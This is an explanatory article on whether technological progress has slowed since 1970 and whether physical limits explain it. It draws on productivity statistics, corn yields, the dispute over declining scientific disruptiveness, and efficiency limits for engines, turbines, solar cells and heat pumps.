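# Slowing technological progress and physical limits

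## What slowing progress and physical limits mean

Technological progress is the improvement over time in what people can make or do with a given amount of labour, material and energy. By the usual economic measures, it has been slower in the United States since about 1970 than in the previous half-century. In that time, several technologies that engineers and governments promised have come late or not at all. Some observers point to fusion power and far better batteries, which engineers have promised for decades but not delivered, and conclude that the laws of physics must stand in the way.

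In *If progress has stalled, we need to know why*, Jason Crawford lists other disappointments. Nuclear power grew quickly until the 1970s and then levelled off at about a fifth of US electricity. Concorde carried paying passengers faster than sound for 27 years, but its service ended in 2003. Twelve astronauts walked on the Moon, but nobody has done so since 1972. All three are physically possible, since they have already worked, so a delay on its own is weak evidence of a physical limit.

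### Four causes of a stall

A technology stalls when it improves very slowly for a long time or fails to reach the people it was meant for. A stall has at least four possible causes, and the effect of spending more on research depends on the cause.

Progress may slow because a technology is nearing a physical limit, in which case extra effort brings smaller and smaller gains, and finally none. In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, the writer Magnus Vinding (2021) gives the example of electric pumps and motors, which already run at around 90 percent efficiency. A motor at that level can improve by a ninth at most.

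Rising difficulty can look like a physical limit, but extra effort still produces progress, though each advance takes more effort than the last. Clancy's *Are ideas getting harder to find?* cites figures from the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors showing that chipmakers doubled the number of transistors on a circuit about every two years for half a century, while the research effort behind each doubling grew nearly twentyfold. This kind of progress slows when the research budget stops growing and picks up when the budget grows again.

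When progress slows for lack of money or permission, the knowledge exists or is within reach, but nobody will pay for the next step or the law does not allow it. A new funder or a change in the rules could then make a large difference fairly quickly, while more laboratory work would make little.

A lack of demand means that a technology works but too few people want it at its price. Crawford notes that the middle class could never afford Concorde. A faster Concorde would not have solved that problem, though a much cheaper one might have.

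These causes can act together, since difficult research makes products expensive and few buyers want expensive products. A physical limit is especially hard to tell from rising difficulty using spending records alone, because each improvement also costs more as a technology approaches a limit. Telling them apart requires working out where the limit is and measuring how far the technology is from it.

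A long stall can be mistaken for a physical limit, as the history of American corn shows. The agronomist Bob Nielsen (2023) reports in *Historical Corn Grain Yields in the U.S* that yields averaged about 26 bushels per acre (1.6 tonnes per hectare) from 1866, when official estimates begin, until about 1936. Farmers selected and saved seed throughout those 70 years, but yields barely rose. In 1930, someone looking at these figures could have concluded that the plant had reached its natural limit. Then farmers adopted hybrid corn, and yields began to rise by about 0.8 bushels per acre each year. From the mid-1950s, they rose by about 1.9 bushels per acre each year. Yields today are around seven times the old average.

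The stall had to do partly with poor seed and farming practice and partly with economics. Hybrids out-yielded the older varieties before the 1930s, but according to research Nielsen cites, they did not pay well enough for farmers to switch. After the drought of 1936 showed how well hybrids withstood dry conditions, demand jumped, and seed companies put their profits into better strains.

### Absolute and proportional progress

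The rate of progress is the change in some measure of performance per year, expressed as an amount or a percentage. The choice can affect whether progress appears to slow. Clancy again uses corn as an example. Between 1980 and 2008, US agricultural research stayed roughly constant, and yields rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year, from roughly 100 bushels to 150. Annual percentage growth still fell by a third, from 1.5 percent to 1.0 percent, because the same 1.5 bushels was being added to a larger harvest. To keep growing at 1.5 percent, a yield of 150 bushels per acre would have to rise by 2.25 bushels a year.

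Economists who study research productivity generally define it as the proportional improvement in a technology divided by the research effort spent on it. By that definition, the productivity of corn research fell by a third. They use proportional improvement because, in growth theory, a steady percentage rise in income per person requires a steady percentage rise in technology. Critics accept the harvest figures but argue that if the same effort brings the same number of extra bushels every year, corn has not become harder to improve.

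Bloom and his co-authors measure research effort in "effective researchers", which means research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker. In Clancy's illustration, an industry spends $20 million in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000. Spending has quadrupled, but the effective number of researchers is 1,000 in both years.

Clancy's 1.5 bushels is a round figure for a simple example. The agricultural economist Scott Irwin fitted a trend of 1.92 bushels a year to the yields of 1980 to 2023 in *Is the Trend Rate of Growth in the U.S. Average Corn Yield* (2024). Growth still slows in percentage terms with his figure, because 1.92 bushels is 1.9 percent of a 100-bushel crop but about 1.0 percent of the record 186.5 bushels that USDA's *Crop Production 2025 Summary* (2026) gives for 2025.

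Irwin's main question was whether the trend had recently weakened. From 2013 to 2023 yields rose by only about one bushel a year, and some analysts thought technological progress had slowed. Irwin built a statistical model that accounts for rainfall, temperature and late planting, then tested for a change in the trend starting in 2013, 2014 or 2015. He found no significant change and concluded that the weather had probably been worse than average. After the good seasons of the 1960s and the decade after 1995, observers had made the opposite mistake, crediting technology with gains that owed much to the weather. A single year's drop can also exceed several years of trend growth. In November the US Department of Agriculture cut its forecast for the 2026 crop to 179.6 bushels an acre, according to DTN Progressive Farmer's *USDA Lowers Corn Yield to 179.6 BPA* (2026), which puts the fall from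 2025 at more than three years of trend growth.

A forecast for corn was also too high. When genetically modified varieties spread, some seed-industry experts predicted an average yield of nearly 300 bushels by 2030, but yields have kept growing at their old pace of 1.9 bushels a year. At that rate, the 2025 record would grow to about 196 bushels by 2030 and take about another 55 years to reach 300. Nielsen explains that the new traits protect a crop from insects and weeds without raising the yield it is capable of.

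### Total factor productivity

No single yield figure exists for a whole economy, so economists use total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. They subtract the growth in labour and capital from the growth in output and treat the remainder as a sign of technological progress. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026), output of US private businesses outside farming grew by 2.6 percent in 2025. Capital grew by 2.7 percent and labour by 1.1 percent, or 1.7 percent combined when weighted by their shares of costs. TFP therefore grew by 0.8 percent (the figures don't subtract exactly because of rounding).

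TFP growth is a remainder, so it includes everything that the other terms leave out. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical notes* mention efficiency improvements, returns to scale and the movement of resources between uses alongside technological change. TFP growth can therefore fall because consumers spend more on services or workers move house less often, even if technological progress has not slowed.

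Standard growth theory has TFP rising by a constant percentage, so its level after *t* years is A₀e^(gt), where A₀ is the starting level and g the growth rate. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) compares this with a straight line, A₀ + bt, in which TFP gains the same amount b every year. If US TFP is set to 1 in 1947, it has since gained about 0.025 a year. That was 2.5 percent growth at the start. After 40 years the level had doubled, so the same gain was 1.25 percent, and after 60 years it was 1 percent. This fall in the growth rate is expected if growth is linear, but under the exponential model it is a slowdown that needs explaining.

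*Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) found breaks in the line in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930, when the size of the yearly gains changed. A forecast that extends the present line therefore assumes that there will be no new break. In The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?*, Crawford accepted the fit to recent decades but objected that growth over the very long run has been faster than linear, and that the model does not explain how often the breaks come or how large they are.

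### S-curves, limits and headroom

Individual technologies often follow an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as they near a ceiling. Light-emitting diodes (LEDs) have gone through much of this curve. Laser Focus World's *Researchers push LED performance* (2005) reported that the light LEDs produced per watt had risen about tenfold per decade since the 1960s. Some years later, the US Department of Energy said further gains were "becoming harder to achieve".

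The simplest S-curve is the logistic curve. If x is performance, L the ceiling and k a constant, the yearly gain is kx(1 − x/L). Dividing by x gives the percentage growth rate, k(1 − x/L), which falls from the start, even though the yearly gain keeps rising until performance reaches half the ceiling. Falling percentage growth alone is therefore poor evidence that a technology is near its ceiling.

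The ceiling may be physical, practical or economic, and an ordinary lamp illustrates each.

A physical limit follows from a law of nature and holds for every design. Engineers measure a lamp's output in lumens, which weight each colour by how strongly the human eye responds to it. The eye responds most to green, but white light also needs red and blue, so there is a limit to how many lumens per watt even a lamp that wasted no electricity could give. In *Maximum Spectral Luminous Efficacy of White Light*, Thomas Murphy (2013) calculated this limit as 250 to 370 lumens per watt, depending mostly on how much of the red and blue ends of the spectrum is left out.

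A practical limit is the best that a given design and set of materials can do. A common kind of white LED produces blue light and passes it through a coating called a phosphor. The phosphor turns part of the blue light into other colours, which loses some energy. The Department of Energy's *2018 Solid-State Lighting* (2019) puts the practical limit of that design at 255 lumens per watt, and the ultimate limit for LEDs that emit all the colours directly at 325. A manufacturer who reached 255 would need a different kind of lamp to go further.

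An economic limit is the point beyond which an improvement costs more than buyers will pay. In 2014 the Department of Energy named the selling price as one of the greatest barriers to LED lighting, even though LEDs were highly competitive once buyers counted the savings on electricity and replacements. Unlike the other two limits, this one can move when prices change.

Headroom is the factor by which performance could still improve before it meets a stated limit. A lamp that gives 100 lumens per watt has a headroom of 2.55 if it must use a phosphor and 3.25 if it doesn't have to. Larger gaps are easier to count in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten. Murphy estimates in *Limits to economic growth* that LEDs are one order of magnitude better than old incandescent bulbs and a factor of three short of the theoretical limit, which leaves about half an order of magnitude. A factor of three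 would last 48 years if performance improved by 2.3 percent a year, or tenfold per century, but five years at the early pace of LEDs.

Headroom is specific to one measure of one technology. The cost of LED light also fell about tenfold per decade, and no law of optics sets a minimum price for a lamp. Inventors can also switch to a different technology, as they did when they built cars instead of breeding faster horses. According to an essay in The New Atlantis on the work of Vaclav Smil, who studies energy and long-run growth, a period of stagnation may be the top of one S-curve or the bottom of the next, and people living through it cannot tell which. Oil production seemed to peak in the 1970s, until horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing made it rise again.

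### The main views

The economist Robert Gordon argues that American living standards improved faster between 1870 and 1970 than they have since, and he sees no prospect of a comparable improvement. Vinding argues that many technologies are already too close to hard physical limits to become orders of magnitude more efficient. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* extends this argument to the whole economy, predicting that physical limits will end exponential growth relatively soon.

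Bloom and his co-authors argue that new ideas are getting harder to find, so steady percentage growth takes more and more research. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They find that US firms now produce more patents per unit of research than they used to, while their average growth, after allowing for patents, has declined. The investor Peter Thiel blames the slowdown on a culture that has become afraid of risk and hostile to science and technology. Philippon denies that US productivity has slowed at all, because its growth is stable on the additive model.

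## Whether technological progress has slowed

### The case for a slowdown

Robert Gordon argues that some inventions matter far more than others. In *Perspectives on The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he attributes the rapid growth between 1870 and 1970 to the "great inventions" of the late nineteenth century, chiefly electricity and the internal combustion engine. Over those hundred years, American life expectancy at birth rose from 45 to 72. Gordon argues that most advances since 1970 have been in entertainment, communication and information processing, while food, clothing, housing, transport and working conditions have improved more slowly than before.

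Computers revived productivity growth from 1994 to 2004. In *Off Its Pinnacle* (2016), Gordon goes through the economy sector by sector and argues that the revival ended because each change computers brought raised productivity only once. By about 2005, offices had replaced typewriters and filing cabinets with networked computers, and he saw little change in office work over the next decade. Shops had already installed bar-code scanners, and banks had installed cash machines.

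Tyler Cowen made a similar case in *The Great Stagnation* (2011). In a passage that Crawford quotes, Cowen wrote that apart from the internet, material life was not so different from life in 1953, since people still drove cars and used refrigerators. Gordon expects slow growth to last, but Cowen predicted that the stagnation would end within twenty years.

Crawford was at first sceptical that progress had slowed, but changed his mind after comparing 1975–2025 with 1875–1925. Both periods had a revolution in information, the earlier one from the telephone and radio and the later one from the personal computer, internet and smartphone. But the earlier period also had electric power, the internal combustion engine, synthetic plastics and fertilisers, and the germ theory of disease. Crawford adds that American energy use per person grew for well over a century but has stayed flat since about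 1970. Better efficiency explains some of this change, but efficiency was also improving before 1970.

Comparisons like these depend on what is counted. Airliners fly slightly slower than they used to, but they are also safer, quieter and more fuel-efficient. In *Maybe There is No Technological Slowdown*, Clancy asks which of these changes should decide whether aviation has stagnated. Using TFP avoids this choice because it adds up the whole economy in monetary terms.

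### Productivity growth since 1920

The table's figures for the whole economy are Gordon's, as reported in *Tech Slowdown Threatens the American Dream* (2016). The figures for private business outside farming come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026).

| Period | Coverage | TFP growth, percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1920–1970 | Whole economy | 1.89 |
| 1970–1994 | Whole economy | 0.57 |
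| 1994–2004 | Whole economy | 1.03 |
| 2004–2014 | Whole economy | 0.40 |
| 1990–2000 | Private business outside farming | 0.9 |
| 2000–2007 | Private business outside farming | 1.3 |
| 2007–2019 | Private business outside farming | 0.6 |
| 2019–2025 | Private business outside farming | 1.0 |

Gordon's growth rates imply that the output Americans got from a given amount of labour and capital grew about two-and-a-half-fold from 1920 to 1970, but only by about a third from 1970 to 2014. Output per hour grew by 2.82 percent a year in the first period and 1.62 percent in the second. Education and extra capital contributed about the same in both periods, so Gordon attributes the difference to innovation.

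Part of the slowdown could be arithmetic, since percentage growth falls as TFP rises if TFP gains the same amount each year, as in Philippon's additive model. But Gordon's figures imply that the absolute gains shrank too. If TFP is set to 1 in 1920, it rises by about 0.031 a year until 1970 and by about 0.019 a year from 1970 to 2014, which is roughly 40 percent less.

Another objection is that GDP misses much of what people gain from free online services. Crawford answers that the estimated gains are at most a tenth of the output lost to the slowdown. Gordon argues that GDP missed even more before 1970. It left out most of the value of running water and indoor bathrooms, and of a fall in infant mortality from 22 percent in 1890 to below 1 percent. There was no consumer price index for cars until 1936, so the statistics also missed much of the early improvement in cars. Better measurement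 would therefore probably make the slowdown look larger.

The latest productivity figures are better than those of the 2010s, though they vary a lot from year to year. Total factor productivity rose by 3.9 percent in 2021, fell by 1.1 percent in 2022 and rose by 1.6 percent in 2023, according to FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026). Output per hour has grown by 2.5 percent a year since the start of 2023, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026), up from 1.5 percent between 2005 and 2022.

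Some of that gain may not come from technology. Firms can raise output for a while by running their machines longer and getting more effort from their workers. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) estimates this effect and removes it. In the year to mid-2026, TFP rose by 1.1 percent before this adjustment but fell by about 0.4 percent after it. In *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (May 2026), the bank's economists found no strong evidence yet of a lasting change. They noted that economists recognised the surge of the 1990s only once it was well under way.

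Gordon forecast that output per hour would grow by 1.2 percent a year from 2015 to 2040. He started with the average for 1970–1994 and 2004–2015, 1.38 percent, which leaves out the computer revival in between, and subtracted 0.18 points for slower gains in education. His forecast looks low so far. Output per hour in private business outside farming grew by 2.2 percent a year from 2019 to 2025, though the comparison is loose because his forecast also covers government. He based his better-known prediction, that the typical American's disposable income would grow by only 0.3 percent a year, mainly on retirement, inequality and taxes, and assumed that innovation would continue at about its recent pace.

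### Vollrath's account of slower growth

The economist Dietrich Vollrath argues that American growth could have slowed as it did without any slowdown in technology. His book *Fully Grown* is about a later break than Gordon's. Output per person grew by 2.25 percent a year in the second half of the twentieth century and by 1.00 percent in the first two decades of the twenty-first. Clancy sets out how Vollrath divides the missing 1.25 percentage points:

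- 0.80 points come from slower growth in human capital, meaning the number of workers, their hours and their skills
- 0.20 points come from a shift in spending from goods to services
- 0.15 points come from less movement of workers and business between firms
- 0.10 points come from fewer people moving to other parts of the country

The largest part of the growth slowdown comes from human capital, which is separate from TFP. Baby boomers raised the share of Americans who worked, and they had more schooling than their parents. In an essay for LSE Business Review, Vollrath estimates that by 1990 these changes were adding about 1.25 percentage points to annual growth, compared with the years just after the Second World War. The boost disappeared as the boomers aged.

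The shift to services lowers TFP growth even if no industry slows down. Suppose productivity grows by 2 percent a year in goods and 0.5 percent in services. If people spend 60 percent of their money on goods, average growth is 1.4 percent. If they spend 40 percent on goods, it is 1.1 percent. Productivity grows more slowly in services partly because customers often pay for somebody's attention. A laptop works just as well if half as many people made it, but a restaurant with half its usual staff gives worse service.

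This explains much of the slowdown since 2000 but little of the one Gordon describes. Gordon measures output per hour, so a fall in the share of people who work does not directly affect his figures. Vollrath estimates that the shift to services has taken 0.2 to 0.25 percentage points off growth since the middle of the twentieth century. TFP growth in Gordon's figures fell by about 1.25 points after 1970, so the shift to services would account for at most a fifth of that fall.

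The smaller items may also be related to technology. Clancy points out that fewer new firms may be starting because there are fewer new inventions to build a business on. Other possible reasons are that large firms have gained market power or that the workforce is growing more slowly.

### Papers and patents

Some researchers have tried to measure new ideas more directly, through citations in scientific papers and patents. In *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021), Park, Leahey and Funk used the CD index, which is meant to distinguish work that replaces earlier ideas from work that builds on them. *Nature* published the study in 2023.

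The index assumes that if a paper makes older work obsolete, later authors will cite the paper without citing the older work. To compute it, one takes all the papers from the next five years that cite the paper itself or any of its references, and divides them into three groups. F is the number that cite only the paper, B the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R the number that cite only its references. The index is then

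CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

and runs from −1 for work that only consolidates to 1 for work that only disrupts. If six later papers cite only the original, two cite both and four cite only its references, the index is (6 − 2) / 12, or 0.33. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62. A 1965 paper by Kohn and Sham, which used established theorems to calculate the structure of electrons and also won a Nobel Prize, scores −0.22.

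Park and colleagues computed the index for 25 million papers and 3.5 million patents. The average for papers fell between 1945 and 2010, from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. The average for drug and medical patents fell from 0.38 in 1980 to 0.03 in 2010. The researchers doubted that the decline came from easy discoveries running out, because fields would be unlikely to run out of them at the same rate. They found that scientists were drawing on a narrower range of earlier work and citing themselves more often.

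"Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time" reports that average disruptiveness fell while the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed nearly constant. The average fell because the number of other papers and patents grew so much. If 1,000 of 10,000 papers are highly disruptive in one year and 1,000 of 100,000 in a later one, the share falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, although the number of breakthroughs is the same. This is closer to a fall in results per unit of research effort than to a fall in the number of results.

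### The dispute over missing references

The index can be too high when a database is missing a paper's reference list. In the example above, eight later papers cite the original. Two of them also cite its references, and four other papers cite only those references. Without the reference list, nobody can identify the two or the four, so F becomes eight, B and R become zero, and the score rises from 0.33 to 1.

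In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst, Algaba and colleagues found that the data behind the study included 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of exactly 1. A fault in the plotting software had left them out of a published chart, but the averages included them. Most such records listed no references in the patent data and in a second database of papers that the critics used to check references, and their share fell over time. When the critics removed the records with a score of 1, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank substantially for patents. They then looked up 100 papers and 100 patents with no listed references, and 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references.

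Records like these were only about 4 percent of the papers in the main database, but they can have a large effect on a field's average score. If that average is 0.04, four records in every hundred with a score of 1 would be enough to produce all of it.

In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), Park, Leahey and Funk objected to the critics' second database. About a fifth of the items they could match in it were editorials, books, reviews and other material that rarely cites anything, including 456 *For Dummies* guides. Of the 100 papers the critics sampled, 48 were also in the database Park and colleagues had used, which correctly listed the references for 45 of them. Some papers were published without references, including the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on quantum entanglement, so removing all such papers would also remove some major discoveries.

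Park and colleagues then ran the critics' statistical model, which controls for papers with no references, on the original data. The index still fell by 0.082 for papers between 1945 and 2010 and by 0.155 for patents between 1980 and 2010. Both declines were statistically significant. They compare the decline for papers to the gap between an average paper, at 0.040, and a Nobel-winning one, at 0.131.

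But 0.082 is less than a quarter of the drop in the original averages for the physical sciences, and about a sixth of the drop for the social sciences. Missing references do not explain the whole difference, since the model also adjusts for longer reference lists and other changes in citation habits. Still, the steep curves in the *Nature* paper exaggerate the decline.

Another problem with the patent figures is that the study left out citations to patents from before 1976, according to the University of Basel's *Research has lost none of its innovative drive*. Most patents from the early 1980s cite patents that old, so many of them look disruptive only because those citations are missing. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) reports that the number of highly disruptive patents has risen since 1980, particularly in information technology.

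*Nature* published the critique in 2026 under a milder title, *Dataset Artefacts Can Partially Drive the Measured Decline in Disruption*, with a reply by Park, Leahey and Funk (2026). The two sides have not resolved the dispute. Holst's university, VUB, reports that the critics see no convincing evidence that research has become less groundbreaking.

On the other side, *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline. Its five authors include Park, Leahey and Funk. Many of the studies apply similar formulas to the same databases, so the list is far from 105 independent tests. The studies that don't rely on citation data are more useful. One, based on the text of US patents, found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Others found declines in car models, mobile phones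 and Japanese woodblock prints. Early products in a new field have few predecessors to resemble, so some of these declines may only reflect a field growing older. Exceptions also tend to come from young fields, such as AI research, which one study found became more disruptive after 2014.

Evidence from language suggests a different date for the decline. Park and colleagues found that the ratio of different words to total words in paper titles fell sharply, mostly before 1970. But such a ratio tends to fall as the number of titles grows, because common words keep recurring. Staša Milojević avoided this problem by taking the same number of phrases from paper titles each year. According to Clancy, she found that the number of different phrases grew from 1900 until about 2005 and has declined since.

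The evidence supports the claim that the average paper has become modestly less disruptive, but not that science produces fewer breakthroughs each year than it did in 1950.

### The case against a general slowdown

*Isolated narratives of progress* accepts that TFP has stagnated but denies that technology has. It argues that progress is the sum of many S-curves that rise at different times. Growth surges when several reinforce one another, as when the Bessemer process cut the cost of steel by 80 percent and made railways and skyscrapers cheaper to build. Between surges, each technology may keep improving while the economy seems to stand still. The theory fits the historical record, but it would fit almost any record because it gives no way to predict the next surge.

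Data on individual technologies offer a better test. In *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), Basnet and Magee start from the finding that technical performance usually improves exponentially, at rates from 3 to 65 percent a year. Performance doubles in about 23 years at the slowest rate and in less than a year and a half at the fastest.

Basnet and Magee attribute the exponential growth to inventors combining old ideas into new ones. The more ideas there are, the faster new ones appear. A technology benefits less if its parts strongly affect one another, because changing one part means changing others, so engineers can use fewer of the new ideas. Machines that carry power are harder to divide into independent parts than chips that carry information, and they have side effects such as corroding battery electrodes.

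On this account, engines and batteries would improve more slowly than chips even if nothing had gone wrong with research. This is a partial answer to the complaint that recent progress has been confined to computers, but it does not explain why transport and energy changed so much faster before 1970 than afterwards.

Studies of cost support the same conclusion. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues compared forecasting rules on 62 technologies. The best was Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage (the learning rate) each time cumulative production doubles. A rule under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year did almost as well. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), Farmer and François Lafond modelled the costs of 53 technologies as steady exponential trends with random shocks,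 which let them estimate the likely size of forecast errors. Both studies rely on technologies with long cost records, so products that failed early are probably under-represented.

Solar panels are among the fastest-improving technologies outside computing. Max Roser, in *Why did renewables become so cheap so fast?* (2020), puts the inflation-adjusted price of a solar module at $106 per watt in 1976 and $0.38 in 2019, a fall of about 12 percent a year. The price fell by around 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative installed capacity. Battery prices have also fallen substantially.

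AI has become cheaper much faster than that. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of achieving a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold each year. In less than 18 months from January 2025, the cost per question of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents to 0.04 cents. At the average rate, that 750-fold drop would have taken about two and a half years.

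Such rapid gains can coexist with slow TFP growth because each industry counts in proportion to its share of spending. If an industry makes up 0.5 percent of spending and its productivity grows 20 percent a year, it adds only 0.1 percentage points to economy-wide growth. According to a Cato Institute volume, industries producing information technology made up only 2.5 percent of US output over the postwar period but have accounted for most TFP growth since the 1970s. This supports both sides, since progress has been very fast in a small part of the economy and slow enough elsewhere to hold the total down.

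### Where the measures agree and where they differ

The productivity series and the technology curves both show that progress has continued. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) since 1970 has mostly been between a fifth and two-thirds of Gordon's rate for 1920–1970, which is strong evidence of a slowdown in the American economy. Cheaper solar panels and AI are consistent with that slowdown, because TFP also covers housing, health care and everything else that people buy.

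Different measures give different dates for when progress slowed. Gordon dates the slowdown to around 1970, and Vollrath studies one around 2000. The disruptiveness of papers fell fastest in the first decades after 1945, when productivity was growing quickly, while the variety of phrases in their titles began to fall only around 2005. Research can take decades to affect the economy, but dates this far apart are hard to explain by a single cause.

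## The view that technologies are nearing physical limits

Vinding, Murphy and the energy analyst Mark Mills argue that the laws of physics will stop much of today's technology from improving as it has in the past. Vinding and Murphy calculate that computing power and energy use could go on growing for centuries before no machine of any design could keep up. Other limits are much closer, and only these could have slowed progress since 1970. Many ordinary machines, such as electric motors and wind turbines, already achieve most of the efficiency that physics allows.

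### Ultimate limits on computing and energy use

In its broadest form, Moore's law holds that computers double both their processing speed and the amount of information they can process every two years. The physicist Seth Lloyd, whom Vinding quotes, calculated the physical limit on the speed of a one-kilogram computer. Under quantum mechanics, each operation takes at least roughly ħ/E, where E is the available energy and ħ is a constant of nature, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. By Einstein's formula E = mc², a kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. A computer that used all of it could perform at most about 10⁵¹ operations a second. Nobody knows how to build one, since it would have to contain and control as much energy as a 20-megaton bomb releases.

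Lloyd compared this with computers that performed 10¹⁰ operations a second, and put the overall gap at 40 orders of magnitude. That is about 133 doublings, which would take about 266 years at two years each, close to Lloyd's own figure of 250. The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman found that Moore's law could not last more than 600 years, even if a civilisation spread through space at the speed of light.

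Murphy makes a similar calculation for energy. He assumes that the world's energy use, now about 18 terawatts (18 trillion watts), grows by 2.3 percent a year, or tenfold per century, which is roughly its pace over the past hundred years. In about 400 years, it would exceed the energy in all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, about 174,000 terawatts. It would pass the output of the Sun in about 1,300 years and the combined output of all the stars in the Milky Way in about 2,400.

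A new energy source such as fusion would not remove the limit, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. The Earth loses heat by radiating it into space, and it radiates more only if it gets hotter. Waste heat now adds about 0.1 watts per square metre, a tenth of the energy imbalance behind climate change. After 400 years of growth at Murphy's rate, waste heat would equal the heat the Earth absorbs from the Sun, and soon afterwards the surface would reach the boiling point of water.

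These limits are too distant to explain slow progress today. If energy use follows a logistic curve whose ceiling is all the sunlight reaching the Earth, its growth rate is k(1 − x/L), where k is the initial growth rate, x is current use (18 terawatts) and L is the ceiling (174,000 terawatts). With k at 2.3 percent, the growth rate would by now have fallen to 2.2998 percent. Lloyd's limit would have slowed the growth of computing even less.

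Murphy offers the projection as an illustration, not a forecast. He expects energy use to stop growing much sooner, perhaps within decades, because fossil fuels will run short and nobody has identified a new source of energy in the last 50 years. A shortage of fossil fuels could slow growth, but they are only one source of energy, and sunlight alone supplies nearly ten thousand times as much as people use.

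He also argues that economic growth must stop soon after energy use stops growing. The world economy uses about 1 percent less energy per dollar of output each year, so in principle it could keep growing on a fixed supply of energy. Murphy imagines an economy in which half of activity depends on physical resources, and those resources stop growing. If the whole economy still grew tenfold each century, the physical half would shrink to 5 percent of the total after one century and 0.5 percent after two. Food and energy would become almost free compared with people's incomes. Murphy finds this absurd, because everyone needs them and whoever owned them could raise the price.

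Food and energy would plausibly keep some minimum share of spending, but that would slow growth without ending it. If they stayed at a quarter of spending and did not grow at all, while everything else grew by 2 percent a year, the economy would still grow by 1.5 percent. Growth would stop only if people also ran out of ways to improve everything else, which they surely would over thousands of years. Vinding, building on a calculation by the economist Robin Hanson, works out that if the world economy kept doubling every 15 years, in about 3,000 years each atom in the galaxy would have to support one person at today's standard of living.

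### How close today's machines are to their limits

Mark Mills, a fellow of the Manhattan Institute think tank, argued in an article for the oil and gas publisher Hart Energy (2019) that wind power, solar power and combustion engines have no tenfold gains left. He wrote that the cost of solar and wind hardware fell more than tenfold in the first two decades after it went on sale, but that its performance now improves by only a few percent at a time. In his view, gains slow like this for every machine as engineers approach physical limits. Murphy likewise expects much less than a tenfold improvement in the efficiency of most things that use energy.

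The limits follow from fairly simple physics. An engine that runs on heat has to discard some of it. When the engine takes heat Q from a source at absolute temperature T₁, it lowers the source's entropy, a measure of disorder, by Q/T₁. Total entropy cannot fall, so the engine must raise the entropy of its surroundings by at least as much, which it does by releasing heat into them. If the surroundings are at temperature T₂, it must release at least Q × T₂/T₁. This leaves at most a fraction 1 − T₂/T₁ of the heat to do useful work, which is called the Carnot limit.

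The Carnot limit, the largest share of heat that an engine can convert to work, is 80 percent when fuel burns at 1,500 kelvin and the surroundings are at 300 kelvin (27°C). Mills gives the same limit for engines that burn oil or gas. The best of them converted 50 to 60 percent in 2019. A hotter flame would raise the limit, but engineers would need materials that could withstand the heat.

A wind turbine can't capture all the energy in the wind, because air that gave up all its energy would stop moving and block the air behind it. If the air leaves a turbine at a fraction *a* of its original speed, the turbine captures ½(1 + a)(1 − a²) of the wind's energy. This share is greatest when *a* is one-third, where it reaches 16/27, or about 59 percent, a maximum called the Betz limit. Mills reports that modern turbines already exceeded 45 percent in 2019.

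An ordinary solar cell absorbs light with a single material, which responds only to photons (particles of light) above a certain energy. Weaker photons pass through it, and stronger ones lose their surplus energy as heat. Some of the electrons that light sets free also fall back before they reach the wires. Because of these losses, such a cell can convert at most 33.7 percent of the energy in sunlight into electricity, which is known as the Shockley–Queisser limit (pv Europe, *LONGi lifts silicon-perovskite tandem cell efficiency to 35.5 percent*, 2026). The limit is a share of the photons' energy, though Mills describes it as a share of the photons.

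Vinding puts the efficiency of the best solar panels above 40 percent, which is too high for rooftop panels. His figure probably comes from small laboratory cells under concentrated sunlight. According to pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026), the record for a panel that doesn't concentrate light is 34.4 percent, reached with three layers of expensive materials. The silicon records are 28.1 percent for a large cell and 26.4 percent for a full-size panel. Ordinary silicon cells average 22 to 24 percent, according to a manufacturer quoted in PV Tech's *Oxford PV posts 28.6% efficiency on commercial perovskite-silicon tandem cell*. The cells sold today therefore have rather more room to improve than Vinding's figure implies.

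Heat pumps have much more room for improvement than any of these machines. They move heat instead of producing it, so they can deliver several units of heat for each unit of electricity. The Carnot argument, run in reverse, gives a maximum ratio of T₁/(T₁ − T₂), where T₁ is now the temperature indoors and T₂ the temperature outdoors. At 20°C indoors and 10°C outdoors, the maximum is 293/10, or about 29. The engineer David Denkenberger estimates that today's pumps achieve about four.

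Much of that gap would be hard to close. Heat flows only from hotter things to colder ones, so the fluid inside the pump has to be hotter than the room at one end and colder than the outdoor air at the other. If the difference is ten degrees at each end, the maximum falls to 303/30, or about 10. A larger heat exchanger can work with a smaller difference, but it costs more and takes up more space.

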